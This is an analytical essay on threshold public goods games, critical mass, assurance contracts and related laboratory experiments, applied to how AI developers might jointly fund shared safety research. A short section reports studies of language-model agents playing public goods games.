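The main benefit of safety research may be preventing a disaster. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) models this kind of benefit, with climate change as its main example. Each player starts with an endowment, and contributors give up a fraction *c* of it. If fewer than the required number contribute, everyone faces a probability *r* of losing the endowment.

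Contributing is worthwhile when the probability of being pivotal exceeds *c*/*r*, the cost-to-risk ratio. With an endowment of 10, a cost of 3 and a certain loss if fewer than three of five contribute, the condition is the same as before, 6*p*²(1 − *p*)² = 0.3. If the loss is less than certain, the right-hand side rises, and at *r* = 0.8 it reaches 0.375, the maximum of the left-hand side. Developers who cannot predict each other will therefore sustain contributions only if they think failure is at least 80 percent likely to bring the loss, whereas a developer that knows it is pivotal should contribute at any risk above 30 percent.

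Santos and Pacheco also simulated a population of 50 whose members sometimes made mistakes or tried something new. When the risk was high, these random changes often carried the population past the tipping point, and contributors were in the majority most of the time, wherever the population had started. They found that small groups did better than large ones, whether the threshold was fixed or half the group. They therefore suggest that local climate agreements may work better than world summits.

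However, the model gives each group its own risk, and a group that meets its threshold is safe whatever the others do. This assumption fits regional floods better than a disaster that would affect everyone, such as a company outside the group releasing a dangerous AI system.

The players' choices may also change the risk and the cost of contributing. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, let cooperation, risk and cost evolve together. Cooperation can emerge and persist in their model, but so can the worst case, in which nobody contributes and both the risk and the cost are at their highest.

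### Critical mass among neighbours

In the table of thresholds above, the stable share of contributors always rose with the threshold. In *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki and Perc (2010) found that when players interacted only with others nearby on a grid, cooperation was instead highest at an intermediate threshold.

Their clearest example uses overlapping groups of 25, with half the players contributing at the start. When a group needed two contributors, only a moderate share of players went on contributing, because extra contributors added nothing. When it needed 17, contributors soon died out where they were too sparse. In a few areas, enough of them happened to be close together to meet the threshold, and these clusters grew until contributors dominated the grid. When a group needed 22, there were hardly any such clusters,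 and contributing disappeared quickly.

The failure at 22 probably comes more from the starting point than from the grid. With the same payoffs in a fully mixed population, the tipping point would be about 0.74, so a population that started at one half would fail there too. At 17, the tipping point would be about 0.53, just above the starting share, and local clusters were enough to make up the difference.

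### A threshold model of AI research norms

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) applies a threshold model to AI, but it examines whether researchers follow proposed ethical norms, not whether they contribute research to a shared pool. Cooperating in the model means, for example, taking extra precautions or turning down a lucrative project that would violate the norm.

Each researcher has an endowment of 1 and gives up a fraction *c* of it by following the norm. If enough members of a group follow it, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses a fraction *m* of the endowment with probability *r*. A follower's expected payoff is 1 − *c* if the group succeeds and 1 − *rm* − *c* if it fails, while a researcher who ignores the norm gets 1 or 1 − *rm*.

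LaCroix and Mohseni simulated 100 researchers in groups of up to 20, which could represent laboratories or university departments. Researchers tended to copy others who were doing better and occasionally changed their behaviour at random. The simulations tracked how much time the population spent at each level of cooperation.

Lower costs and greater perceived danger favoured cooperation. Only the product of *r* and *m* matters, so a catastrophe that researchers consider improbable has the same effect as a likely nuisance with the same expected loss. Group size had a surprisingly large effect. A researcher in a group of one secures the benefit by following the norm, but one person's behaviour hardly changes the outcome in a very large group. With a demanding threshold, a mixture of followers and non-followers could in principle be stable, but the population almost never reached that mixture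 or stayed in it.

LaCroix and Mohseni recommend keeping norms undemanding, starting with a few modest proposals and aiming them at small, independent groups. They also recommend making participation voluntary, because people inclined to cooperate could then find each other. This is plausible, but the model does not test it, because its groups form at random. It also leaves untested their suggestion that exaggerating the danger may do less harm than understating it, since nobody in the model loses credibility by exaggerating. They describe their results as tentative hypotheses that need empirical evidence.

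The advice to work in small groups is hard to apply to pooled research. In the model, the threshold is a share of the group, so a smaller group needs fewer cooperators. But a research problem may need the same amount of work however the developers are grouped. If a problem takes three contributors to solve and five developers split into a pair and a trio, the pair cannot solve it, and the trio can solve it only if all three contribute.

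## Who pays first, and what lets a critical mass form?

Developers rarely have to decide at the same moment whether to contribute to a shared pool. One may publish a test suite, and the others can look at it before deciding whether to add anything. In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) analysed groups like this, whose members decide in turn and know how much the others have already given.

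Their main example is a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is about to close, which would lower home values by an average of $20,000. Legal work costing $100,000 would certainly save the school, and smaller sums would buy a smaller chance of saving it. The relation between the money spent and the chance of success is the production function.

### Decelerating and accelerating returns

When returns decelerate, as with discounting, early contributions achieve the most. In a middle-class district, the first phone call to city hall about a pothole might give a 40 percent chance of a repair, the second might raise it to 70 percent and the third to 80 percent. Early contributions achieve almost nothing when returns accelerate, as with synergy. In a poor district with little political influence, 20 calls might give a 1 percent chance, 40 calls 10 percent and 60 calls 90 percent.

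Let P(*r*) be the chance of success once the group has given *r* dollars, and *V* the value of success to one member. That member gains by giving another dollar if

*V* · P′(*r*) > 1,

where P′(*r*) is the increase in the chance of success per extra dollar. With decelerating returns, people give until this no longer holds, and they usually stop short of certain success. With accelerating returns, the condition typically fails at the start. If contributions somehow get past the point where it begins to hold, each one makes the next more attractive, and giving snowballs until the school is safe.

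A company that owned all 1,000 homes would pay the full $100,000 under accelerating returns, because the later gains would make up for the early losses. A thousand separate owners with the same total stake would pay nothing, because each considers only the effect of one small contribution. Free-riding isn't the main difficulty at this stage, because nobody has yet produced anything for others to benefit from. It becomes a problem if the curve flattens later, as it does in many real projects. Oliver and colleagues also assert that most contributions go to decelerating goods, while most missed opportunities have high start-up costs, but they offer no data.

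### What a first contribution can set off

Suppose one homeowner, Jones, would lose $30,000 if the school closed and has $10,000 to give. On one of the accelerating curves, the first $10,000 raises the chance of success by 0.0156. That increase is worth $468 to Jones, who would lose $9,532 by giving. To break even, Jones would need a stake of $641,026, which is $10,000 divided by 0.0156. But if the gift leads others to give the remaining $90,000, the school stays open and Jones gains $20,000 after subtracting the gift.

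Oliver and colleagues call this indirect production. It depends on accelerating returns, because only then does an early contribution make later ones more worthwhile.

The same reasoning can lead everyone to contribute in the synergy example, where only the first two contributions are worth less to their contributors than the cost of 3. Suppose the five developers act in a known order, and each makes one final choice after seeing the earlier ones. The last developer will contribute if at least two others have. The fourth knows this and will contribute if at least one other has. The third will therefore contribute even if nobody has, because the last two will follow. The first two also contribute, because what they gain from the larger final pool exceeds their cost. All five contribute and get 16.28 each. Deciding in turn changes nothing in the linear game, because the last developer free-rides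 whatever the others have done, and so does everyone before it.

A first contributor that wrongly expects the others to follow loses 1. Oliver and colleagues concede that the full chain of calculations is usually too complicated for real people. They think people may simply guess that a good example will lead others to contribute, and that many new activists have found this guess to be wrong.

### Unequal developers

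If every homeowner had the same modest stake and the same few thousand dollars to spend, none would pay first. In this model, a homogeneous group facing accelerating returns therefore has no critical mass. But a builder who owned 50 unsold houses in the neighbourhood would lose $1 million if the school closed, and could pay the whole legal bill and still come out $900,000 ahead.

If one of the five developers valued the pool slightly more than 1.5 times as highly as the others, it would gain by contributing first. Contributions would then stop, because the second is worth only 2.67 to an ordinary developer. If another developer valued the pool at least 1.13 times as highly as an ordinary developer does, it would contribute second, and the remaining three would follow.

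Differences in resources also matter under accelerating returns, because a rich member can contribute enough alone to get past the unproductive early part and reach the steep part. In the simulations by Oliver and colleagues, a rich person with little interest in the good often gained by contributing when a poorer person with more interest did not. Under decelerating returns, the spread of resources made no difference to the average total. The next table illustrates what one developer would get from filling the pool by itself.

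| Contributions by one developer | Cost | Worth to it with synergy | Worth to it in the linear game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.22 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 12.96 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | 19.28 | 10 |

With synergy, a developer able to make four or five contributions would gain by making them alone, even if it valued the pool no more than its rivals did. This assumes that five contributions from one company are worth as much as one from each of five companies. That may be roughly true of testing software but is unlikely for a database of near misses, which is useful partly because it covers different companies.

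### Does a larger group have a better chance?

Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups tend to fail where small ones may succeed. Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), replied that this depends on whether a shared good costs more when more people use it. They imagine the users of a shared computer raising $125 for a software package they can all use. If everyone is willing to give $5, it takes 25 contributors, however large the group is. If $5 is only the average and a few users would give much more, it can take as few as 15 contributors in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more people willing to give large amounts.

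(The paper gives the contributions a standard deviation of $1, but the skewed figures behind these numbers have one of about $2.25. With a symmetric spread of about $1, the pattern is weaker, with 20, 17 and 16 contributors.)

Nöldeke and Peña found that larger groups do worse at a fixed threshold when players are identical and choose independently. Oliver and Marwell consider players who differ, and the largest contributors can find each other and coordinate. Frontier developers are probably closer to Oliver and Marwell's players. Even so, adding ten small companies to the five developers would do little to start a pool, because the help comes from adding an unusually rich or interested member.

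### What became of the theory

Oliver and Marwell's 2001 paper *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* traced 223 citations of their work and found that only 19 of the citing articles engaged with it in detail. They stood by their claims that the shape of the production function matters and that small groups are often at the core of collective action. But they acknowledged that their models lacked detailed supporting data, and that there was little empirical support for the idea that people solve the collective action problem by contract. Theory and data gave more support to the idea that people signal their intentions, or expect their own actions to draw in others.

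Some critics have questioned who starts collective action. Susanne Lohmann studied the protests in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 and argued that they grew because moderates joined early, not because of a core of extremists. If something similar applied to AI developers, a contribution from a company not known for caution might encourage rivals more than one from a company that is. HyoJoung Kim and Peter Bearman concluded from a model of social networks that collective action occurs only if the most interested people are also the best connected.

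Researchers also disputed the role of wealth. In some models, people must give everything they have or nothing, so a rich person with a moderate interest gives nothing. Oliver and Marwell let people give part of what they have, which seems more realistic for companies.

The most relevant challenge for safety data comes from B. K. Thorn and Terry Connolly, who studied databases in which a contribution helps only other people, because the contributor already has the information. In their experiment, people contributed less when the information was more useful to some than to others. Oliver and Marwell point out that the experiment had a linear production function, so it doesn't test their claim about accelerating returns. But incident records have the same basic problem, because a developer learns nothing from sharing its own record unless combining it with the others reveals a pattern.

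### A pledge that needs two signatures

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that must build a dike six feet high to stop a flood. The residents could use an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too. Like the refunds that Palfrey and Rosenthal considered, this removes the fear of paying for nothing, but it removes the temptation to free-ride only if the project needs every resident.

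Such a pledge would greatly reduce the stake Jones needs to join. If the homeowners agree to put up either the full $100,000 between them or nothing, Jones needs a stake above $10,000, compared with $641,026 without the agreement. If they put up only $80,000, which gives a 56 percent chance of success, Jones needs a stake of $17,857.

In the synergy example, a pledge can be much less demanding. Suppose it becomes binding as soon as any two developers sign.

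| Other developers who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.22 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 9.96 | 8.22 |
| 4 | 16.28 | 12.96 |

Signing the pledge is never worse than refusing, and it is better if at least one other developer signs. A lone signatory no longer loses 1, and a developer can no longer free-ride on a single contributor. After two have signed, the third gets back 3.56 for the 3 it contributes, and later ones get back more, so these developers would contribute even without a pledge.

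In the linear game, the same pledge produces exactly two contributors, who get 1 each, while the other three free-ride and get 4 each. Getting all five to contribute in that game requires a pledge that binds only if all five sign. But with strong enough synergy, two willing developers can start a pool that the others then want to join.

The number of signatures the pledge needs depends on how strong the synergy is. If each contribution were worth only 1.2 times as much as the one before, the third would add 2.88, just less than its cost. The pool could then get stuck at two contributors, so the pledge would need three signatures. Developers that are unsure of the returns should therefore set the number somewhat higher, though each extra signature required makes the pledge more likely to fail.

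### Refunds and bonuses

Signing the two-developer pledge brings no gain if nobody else signs. Even a small legal bill could therefore keep everyone from signing first.

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) offers a theoretical reason to expect success anyway. In its model, neighbours each pledge any amount towards a streetlight, and they get their money back if the pledges don't cover the cost. Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. Both pledging nothing is an equilibrium, since neither would pay for the light alone. But it never makes sense to pledge more than 0.6. If each neighbour knows the other won't exceed that amount, each can see that a pledge below 0.4 cannot secure the light, and that a larger pledge will be refunded if the total falls short.

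Bagnoli and Lipman prove that, once they rule out such unreasonable choices, the neighbours build every streetlight worth more to them in total than it costs, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them. The proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. A single collection may fail when there are several possible streetlights, so they propose separate rounds. In a safety pool, this could mean paying for one test suite before collecting for the next.

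Tabarrok proposes a dominant assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur asks each of *N* people to help fund a public good. If too few accept, the entrepreneur pays a bonus *F* to each person who accepted. If enough accept, each of them pays a price *S*, and the entrepreneur supplies the good, which is worth *V* to each person. When the contract requires all *N* to accept, a person who accepts gets either *V* − *S* or *F*, while a person who refuses gets nothing. Accepting is therefore better whatever the others do, as long as *S* is below *V*. In theory, everyone accepts, so the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus.

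A bonus of 0.1 for a developer that signs alone would make signing the better choice in every row of the table above. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) pay the bonus only to early contributors.

The scheme works less well when valuations are private. Tabarrok calculates that if valuations in a large group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the most profitable contract succeeds only half the time, even when the good costs the entrepreneur nothing to produce. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, expresses doubt that such contracts can raise much money where it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. This should be a smaller problem with five known companies than with a crowd of strangers, although a company could still hide how much it values the pool.

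### Who pays when three are enough?

In the threshold example, where the pool needs three of the five developers, a pledge that binds once three have signed doesn't settle which three should sign. The three who sign get 7 each, while the other two get 10 each.

Tabarrok shows that a bonus does not solve this problem. If a contract requires only *K* of *N* people, exactly *K* accept, and any set of *K* is possible. The bonus prevents the outcome of nobody signing, because a lone signatory would collect it. But if each developer signs independently with the same probability, adding a bonus as large as 5 to the refund raises the chance of success only from 83 to 86 percent. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment with similar incentives in which the bonus had a larger effect.

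Having the developers decide in turn doesn't help either. The first two refuse because they know the last three will then have to contribute. An early and credible refusal is worth 3 here, whereas with synergy nobody gains by holding out.

A pledge that requires all five signatures would make everyone pay. Each developer would get 7, but the group would spend 15 on a pool that needs only 9. The threat to cancel if anyone refuses is also hard to believe. If one developer refused, the other four would rather let three of them go ahead than get nothing, so the one who refused would probably benefit.

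The developers could instead share the cost in money. If three of them do the research and all five split the bill of 9 equally, each pays 1.8 and nets 8.2. But Bagnoli and Lipman's refund rule allows any division in which no one pays more than the pool is worth to them, so one developer could pay all 9. The developers would have to agree on equal shares separately.

Taking turns leads to the same average. Over ten similar projects, each possible group of three could pay once, so each developer would pay for six projects and average 8.2. Oliver and colleagues observe that neighbourhood groups and university departments fill unpopular posts this way. Taking turns works only if developers that have already had their free rides still pay when their turn comes.

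### Minimum participation in treaties

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Small emitters therefore could not bring the treaty into force alone, however many ratified it. After the United States declined to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states. It opened for signature in 1996 and was still not in force in 2025.

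Both treaties are about restraint, not joint research, but anyone drafting a pledge to a safety pool would face the same choices. If only the number of signatures mattered, two companies with little to offer could trigger the pledge. Requiring specific companies to sign would give each of them a veto.

### Outside money and small steps

In the synergy example, the first contributor loses 1 and the second loses 0.33 before the others join. A government or charity could therefore start the pool by paying those two developers slightly more than 1.33 in total. The full pool would be worth 81.4 to the five developers after their own costs. A funder could also match the first contribution in full. The first developer would then receive a benefit of 4.67 for a cost of 3, and the others would have reason to follow. In the linear game, a funder would have to match more than half of every contribution,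 because no contribution makes the next one worthwhile.

Seed money of this kind can work in practice. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) varied the letters a university sent to 3,000 households and found that both seed money and refunds increased donations.

When returns decelerate, matching has a different use: a keen donor can get less interested members to give first by promising to match their gifts. Otherwise the keenest members tend to give first and use up the most productive opportunities, and the others then see no reason to add anything. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, that order reduced total contributions by as much as 20 to 30 percent compared with the reverse.

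Contributing in small steps reduces the risk of contributing first. Suppose the five developers could give a tenth of a contribution at a time for 0.3, with the same compounding returns. The first tenth would be worth about 0.18 to the developer that gave it, so that developer would risk 0.12 instead of 1. Once contributions totaled about 1.9, each further tenth would be worth at least 0.3 to the developer that gave it.

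Economists disagree more about when small steps are enough than about their value. In *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991), Anat Admati and Motty Perry modelled two partners who take turns paying for a project that is worthless until it is finished. The partners can't recover past payments or commit to future ones, so each has reason to wait for the other to pay more. As a result, they never complete some projects that are worth the total cost.

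Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews reached a more hopeful result in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000). Their players can all contribute in every period and see only the total. If the players are patient, have similar preferences and have a long time to contribute, then in some equilibria they complete the project or come very close. Anyone who falls behind can expect the others to stop, and no one risks much on a single contribution. But in other equilibria nobody contributes, so the developers would still need some reason to expect the better outcome.

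### What developers could verify and enforce

Most of these models measure contributions in money or simply count them, but a pledge of safety research would be harder to check. A company could fulfil it with a weak paper, or with results it would have published anyway.

Existing tests and datasets are easier to exchange. Developers could deposit them with a third party, which would check them and release them once enough companies had contributed. If too few did, the depositors could take their files back, which they couldn't do with a published method. The third party would find it harder to detect what a company had left out, such as its most embarrassing incidents.

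Companies need an enforceable contract to commit each other to research that doesn't exist yet, and a court can order a company to pay money more easily than to produce good research. This favours a joint fund that pays for the work, though the fund might lack the access and knowledge of the developers' own staff. Competition law may also limit what the companies can agree on.

A rich developer could go first without any contract if it expected others to follow or could afford most of the pool alone. A government could cover the early losses and enforce the pledge among companies under its jurisdiction. A charity could pay for the first contributions or guarantee the bonus, but it would need the developers' cooperation for anything that depends on their models or internal records.

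## What happens when people play these games?

Most people in laboratory experiments contribute something in the linear public goods game, at least at first, although a player who cared only about money would contribute nothing. In ten-round games that Isaac, Walker and Thomas ran in 1984 with groups of four and ten students, average contributions fell from 51 percent of the students' money in the first round to 19 percent in the last. Repetition had a noticeable effect when contributors got back 30 percent of what they gave, but not when they got back 75 percent. In the five-developer game, a developer who contributes 3 gets back 2, or 67 percent, so students playing it for money might keep contributing for some time.

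To be of any help, a threshold would have to raise contributions above what people give anyway.

### Thresholds and refunds

In an early test, people contributed no more on average when the group's payout jumped at a threshold than when it rose steadily. Marwell and Ames (1981) review this 1980 experiment of theirs in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* and call the threshold a provision point. They gave high-school students 225 tokens each and told them they belonged to groups of 80. A student could keep tokens for 1 cent each or put them into a group fund. In one version, the fund's payout rose by $44 for every 2,000 tokens. In the other, it stayed below $60 until the group had put in 8,000 of its 18,000 tokens, and then jumped to $320. The students put in an average of 113 tokens in both versions, about half of what they had. Six experts had predicted, on average, that students in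 the second version would put in about 20 percent.

This is weak evidence against thresholds. Each student decided only once, so nobody could learn from a failure. The first version also had small thresholds, because the payout rose only at every 2,000th token. And in a group of 80, one student's decision was unlikely to change the payout in either version.

Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, gave groups time to learn. In each of 45 sessions, ten students played the same game together for 14 or 25 rounds. Every student got ten tokens per round and could usually give any part of them. If the group's contributions reached a threshold, each member received a reward, but any tokens above the threshold were wasted. The table shows how often groups reached a threshold of 50 tokens, excluding one 14-round session. An equal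 share of that threshold was 5 tokens, so even the smallest reward was worth having.

| Reward to each player | Success without refund | Success with refund |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0% | 28% |
| 11 | 12% | 20% |
| 20 | 20% | 44% |
| 30 | 24% | 60% |
| 40 | 48% | Not tested |

Each figure comes from only one to three groups, and success rates varied widely among groups with the same payoffs. With a reward of 30 and no refund, one group succeeded in 11 of 25 rounds and another in only one. Two of the ten players in the second group gave little or nothing throughout.

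The refund helped far more in the laboratory than in the calculation for five developers, where it raised the chance of success only from 78 to 83 percent. The calculation compared groups that had already settled into a stable pattern, while in the laboratory the refund often kept contributions from collapsing before one could form. With a reward of 7.5 and no refund, one group's average contributions fell from 39 tokens in the first five rounds to less than 1 in the last five. A group with the same reward and a refund stayed between 45 and 50 tokens throughout. Its members still tried to get away with giving slightly too little, but the others had no reason to fear losing their money, so they kept trying.

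### When contributions are all or nothing

In some sessions, Cadsby and Maynes made players give either all ten of their tokens or none, so a group needed five contributors out of ten. This is closer to the threshold game for developers, and the earlier reasoning about pivotal players applies. A player is pivotal when exactly four of the other nine contribute, and if players choose independently, the chance of this is at most 26 percent. A contribution costs 10 tokens, so the reward must be at least about 38 for contributing to pay.

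The results fit this surprisingly well. Without a refund, groups offered 30 or less succeeded in 6 of 125 rounds, again leaving out a session of 14 rounds. Groups offered 40 succeeded in 16 of 50, and the one group offered 85 succeeded in 23 of 25. The stable mixture would give success rates of about 60 percent at 40, which is too high, and 90 percent at 85, which is about right. Success rises sharply where the theory predicts, but three groups are too few to establish much.

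A refund again made a large difference. With rewards of 11, 20 and 30, it raised the success rate from 5 to 29 percent.

Groups generally did better when players could give only part of their tokens. Cadsby and Maynes think this is because players could then aim for an obvious amount, an equal share. In the groups that ended up near the threshold, 45 percent of players gave exactly an equal share in the first round. Developers deciding whether to hand over a test suite have no equal share to give, but they could split the cost of a jointly funded one equally.

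### How high should a threshold be?

Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) tested three thresholds in groups of four. As in the model of hunting lionesses, contributions above the threshold brought further benefits. Without a refund, the height of the threshold made no difference in the later rounds. With a refund, groups did much better at the two higher thresholds.

Cadsby and Maynes point out that a higher threshold in this experiment also brought a larger gain. A player who paid an equal share gained 5.4 at the lowest threshold and 12.4 at the highest, so the results don't show that pools should aim high. When they kept this gain constant, a higher threshold made success less common without a refund and had no significant effect with one.

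The size of the benefit relative to the cost seems to matter more. In 2000 Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks analysed earlier threshold experiments together and ran new ones. They found that people contribute more when the "step return" is higher, meaning the group's total benefit divided by the total cost of reaching the threshold. The step return rises from 1.5 to 8 in the table above, and is 50 divided by 9, or about 5.6, in the example with three contributors out of five. At a step return of 6, the groups of ten without a refund succeeded only 24 percent of the time. Croson and Marks put the typical success rate in threshold experiments higher, at around 40 to 60 percent, but many groups still fail to get something that would have benefited every member.

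The order in which a group faces its thresholds can also matter. In *One Step at a Time*, Asher, Casaburi and colleagues (2008) had groups of four play ten rounds in which the threshold either rose from 10 points to 100 or fell from 100 to 10. Every member had 25 points per round. At a threshold of 60, nearly 60 percent of groups succeeded when thresholds had been rising, but only 10 percent when they had been falling. Both kinds of group had played about the same number of rounds by then.

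Most of the difference came from the harm done by early failures. Among people who had not yet played any other version, groups with rising thresholds earned no more at 50 and 60 than groups that had faced a threshold of 55 all along. The experiment therefore gives developers a better reason to avoid an overambitious first project in a safety pool than to spend years on trivial ones.

Agricultural producers who pay for advertising together face a problem similar to a safety pool's. If one year's collection fails, they may lose the staff who would run the next campaign. *Voluntary funding for generic advertising using a provision point* tested a refund scheme with a second, lower threshold that pays only to keep the organisation running. Contributions stayed high overall, and in some settings the producers ended up better off. A safety pool could use a lower threshold to keep a small testing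 team together after failing to fund a larger project.

### Paying to avoid a loss

The best-known experiment on collective risk is by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008). Six people started with €40 each and put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version.

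Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one of ten when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent. Only the failures at 90 percent are puzzling, because success would have left those players much better off. A player who pays an equal share of €20 keeps the other €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player has a chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average at 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Giving up was therefore sensible at 10 percent and no worse than succeeding at 50 percent.

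If a safety pool works the same way, developers who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about whether contributing is worthwhile, even if they trust each other completely.

Later experiments varied how much money players started with or let players communicate. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that players who started with between €20 and €60 divided the effort unjustly. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, which improved outcomes even in culturally mixed groups. Communication did not change the behaviour of committed free-riders, but it helped cooperative players keep paying after their group had fallen behind.

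People also cooperate more after talking in games without a threshold. In a 1977 experiment by Robyn Dawes and colleagues, each player decided only once, and 31 percent contributed without relevant discussion, compared with 71 percent with it.

### When nobody knows the threshold

All these players knew how much their group had to raise. If they had not, the incentive to contribute could have been quite different.

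Suppose again that there are five developers, that a contribution costs 3, and that success is worth 10 to each of them. If the threshold is equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five contributions, each contribution raises the chance of success by a fifth, which is worth 2 to every developer. These are the payoffs of the linear game, so each developer does better by free-riding, whatever the others do. The threshold still exists, but no developer can be confident that its own contribution will decide whether the effort succeeds.

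A little uncertainty does less harm. If the threshold is equally likely to be two, three or four, the second, third and fourth contributions each add one third to the chance of success. Each is therefore worth 3.33, slightly more than it costs, so a pool of four is stable, as is an empty one. If five is also possible, each of these contributions is worth only 2.5, and free-riding is again the better choice.

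Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this reasoning on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

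When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups bought enough. In each of the two that failed, a single player bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the threshold was certain but the loss could be anywhere between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, nine of ten groups bought too few to have any chance of reaching it, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance and also failed. Groups bought an average of 77 chips, compared with 151 when the threshold was certain.

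When the students knew the threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't know it, they proposed higher targets, but 82 percent bought fewer chips than they had pledged, because many used proposals and pledges to get others to contribute.

If this applies to a safety pool, developers can cooperate even when they are quite unsure how much good the pool will do. Not knowing how much work the pool needs before it does any good would be a bigger obstacle to cooperation.

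In the experiment, if the range of possible thresholds is N chips wide, buying one more €1 chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/N and pays the buyer €0.05. The purchase is worthwhile only if N is less than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared ranges above and below this limit, with 100 students for each range.

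| Threshold | Worth of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. No group in the third row avoided it, although the range was only ten chips wider. The results in the first and last rows exactly match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups, which would make the three middle rows the new evidence.

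Even the groups beyond the dividing line still contributed something. Many students bought their ten cheap chips and no expensive ones. In a safety pool, companies might similarly release what costs them little but not take on the expensive work.

Both papers suggest using agreements to create a strong incentive where none exists naturally. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became costly once others had joined. Barrett and Dannenberg also mention technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them, such as those in the MARPOL treaty on oil pollution from tankers. These treaties concern pollution and not joint research, but an assurance contract could create a similar incentive to contribute to a safety pool. The contract would state how many signatures it needs, so everyone would know that threshold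 even though nobody may know how many contributions the research problem needs.

### Returns that rise smoothly

Few experiments have tested the kind of synergy that Hauert and colleagues model. Most have studied constant returns or returns that jump at a threshold. In an early test with smoothly falling returns, Isaac, McCue and Plott (1985) found that groups of ten earned about half of the possible gains in the first round and 9 percent by the fifth.

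Threshold experiments are a poor substitute for experiments on synergy, because players can gain by holding out when there is a threshold but not when there is synergy. People might therefore do better with synergy than with a threshold once a few of them have contributed.

The start could be just as difficult. Contributions collapsed in the sessions without refunds, which suggests that people respond to the risk of paying for nothing. A simple, direct test would give five players the payoffs from the example with *w* = 4/3, with and without the pledge that binds once two have signed. Until someone runs it, the predicted tipping point of 32 percent remains theoretical.

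### Language-model agents

Researchers have also had AI agents play public goods games. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a language model play a 15-round linear game in which agents could choose to join a group whose members rewarded and punished each other. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6 of their 20 tokens on average, while the other models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of one small model, qwen2.5:7b, play a linear game and a threshold game. In both, the agents tended to do worse as they saw more of each other's past choices. In the linear game, they did best when they saw only their own history and an anonymous summary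 of the previous round. These results concern particular models, most of them now old, under particular instructions, and are not evidence about how the companies that build such models would treat a safety pool.

### From students to companies

Students in these experiments risked a few dollars or euros, while a developer might risk months of work by some of its best researchers. Marwell and Ames multiplied the stakes by five in one experiment, so that a student could earn up to $33.25. Contributions fell from 42 percent of tokens to between 28 and 35 percent, depending on how they dealt with differences between interviewers. People may therefore give less when giving costs them more. Developers also answer to investors, so the fact that students give away half their money in a first round is a bad guide to what companies would do.

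Results that depend on self-interest should carry over better to companies, which have at least as much reason as students to welcome a refund, or to contribute when the benefit is large compared with the cost. Results for players with an unusually strong interest in the pool should also carry over better. In groups of four, Marwell and Ames found that players who could profit from their own contributions gave 87 percent of their tokens, while the rest gave about 60 percent. This fits the idea that a developer with an exceptional stake might contribute first.

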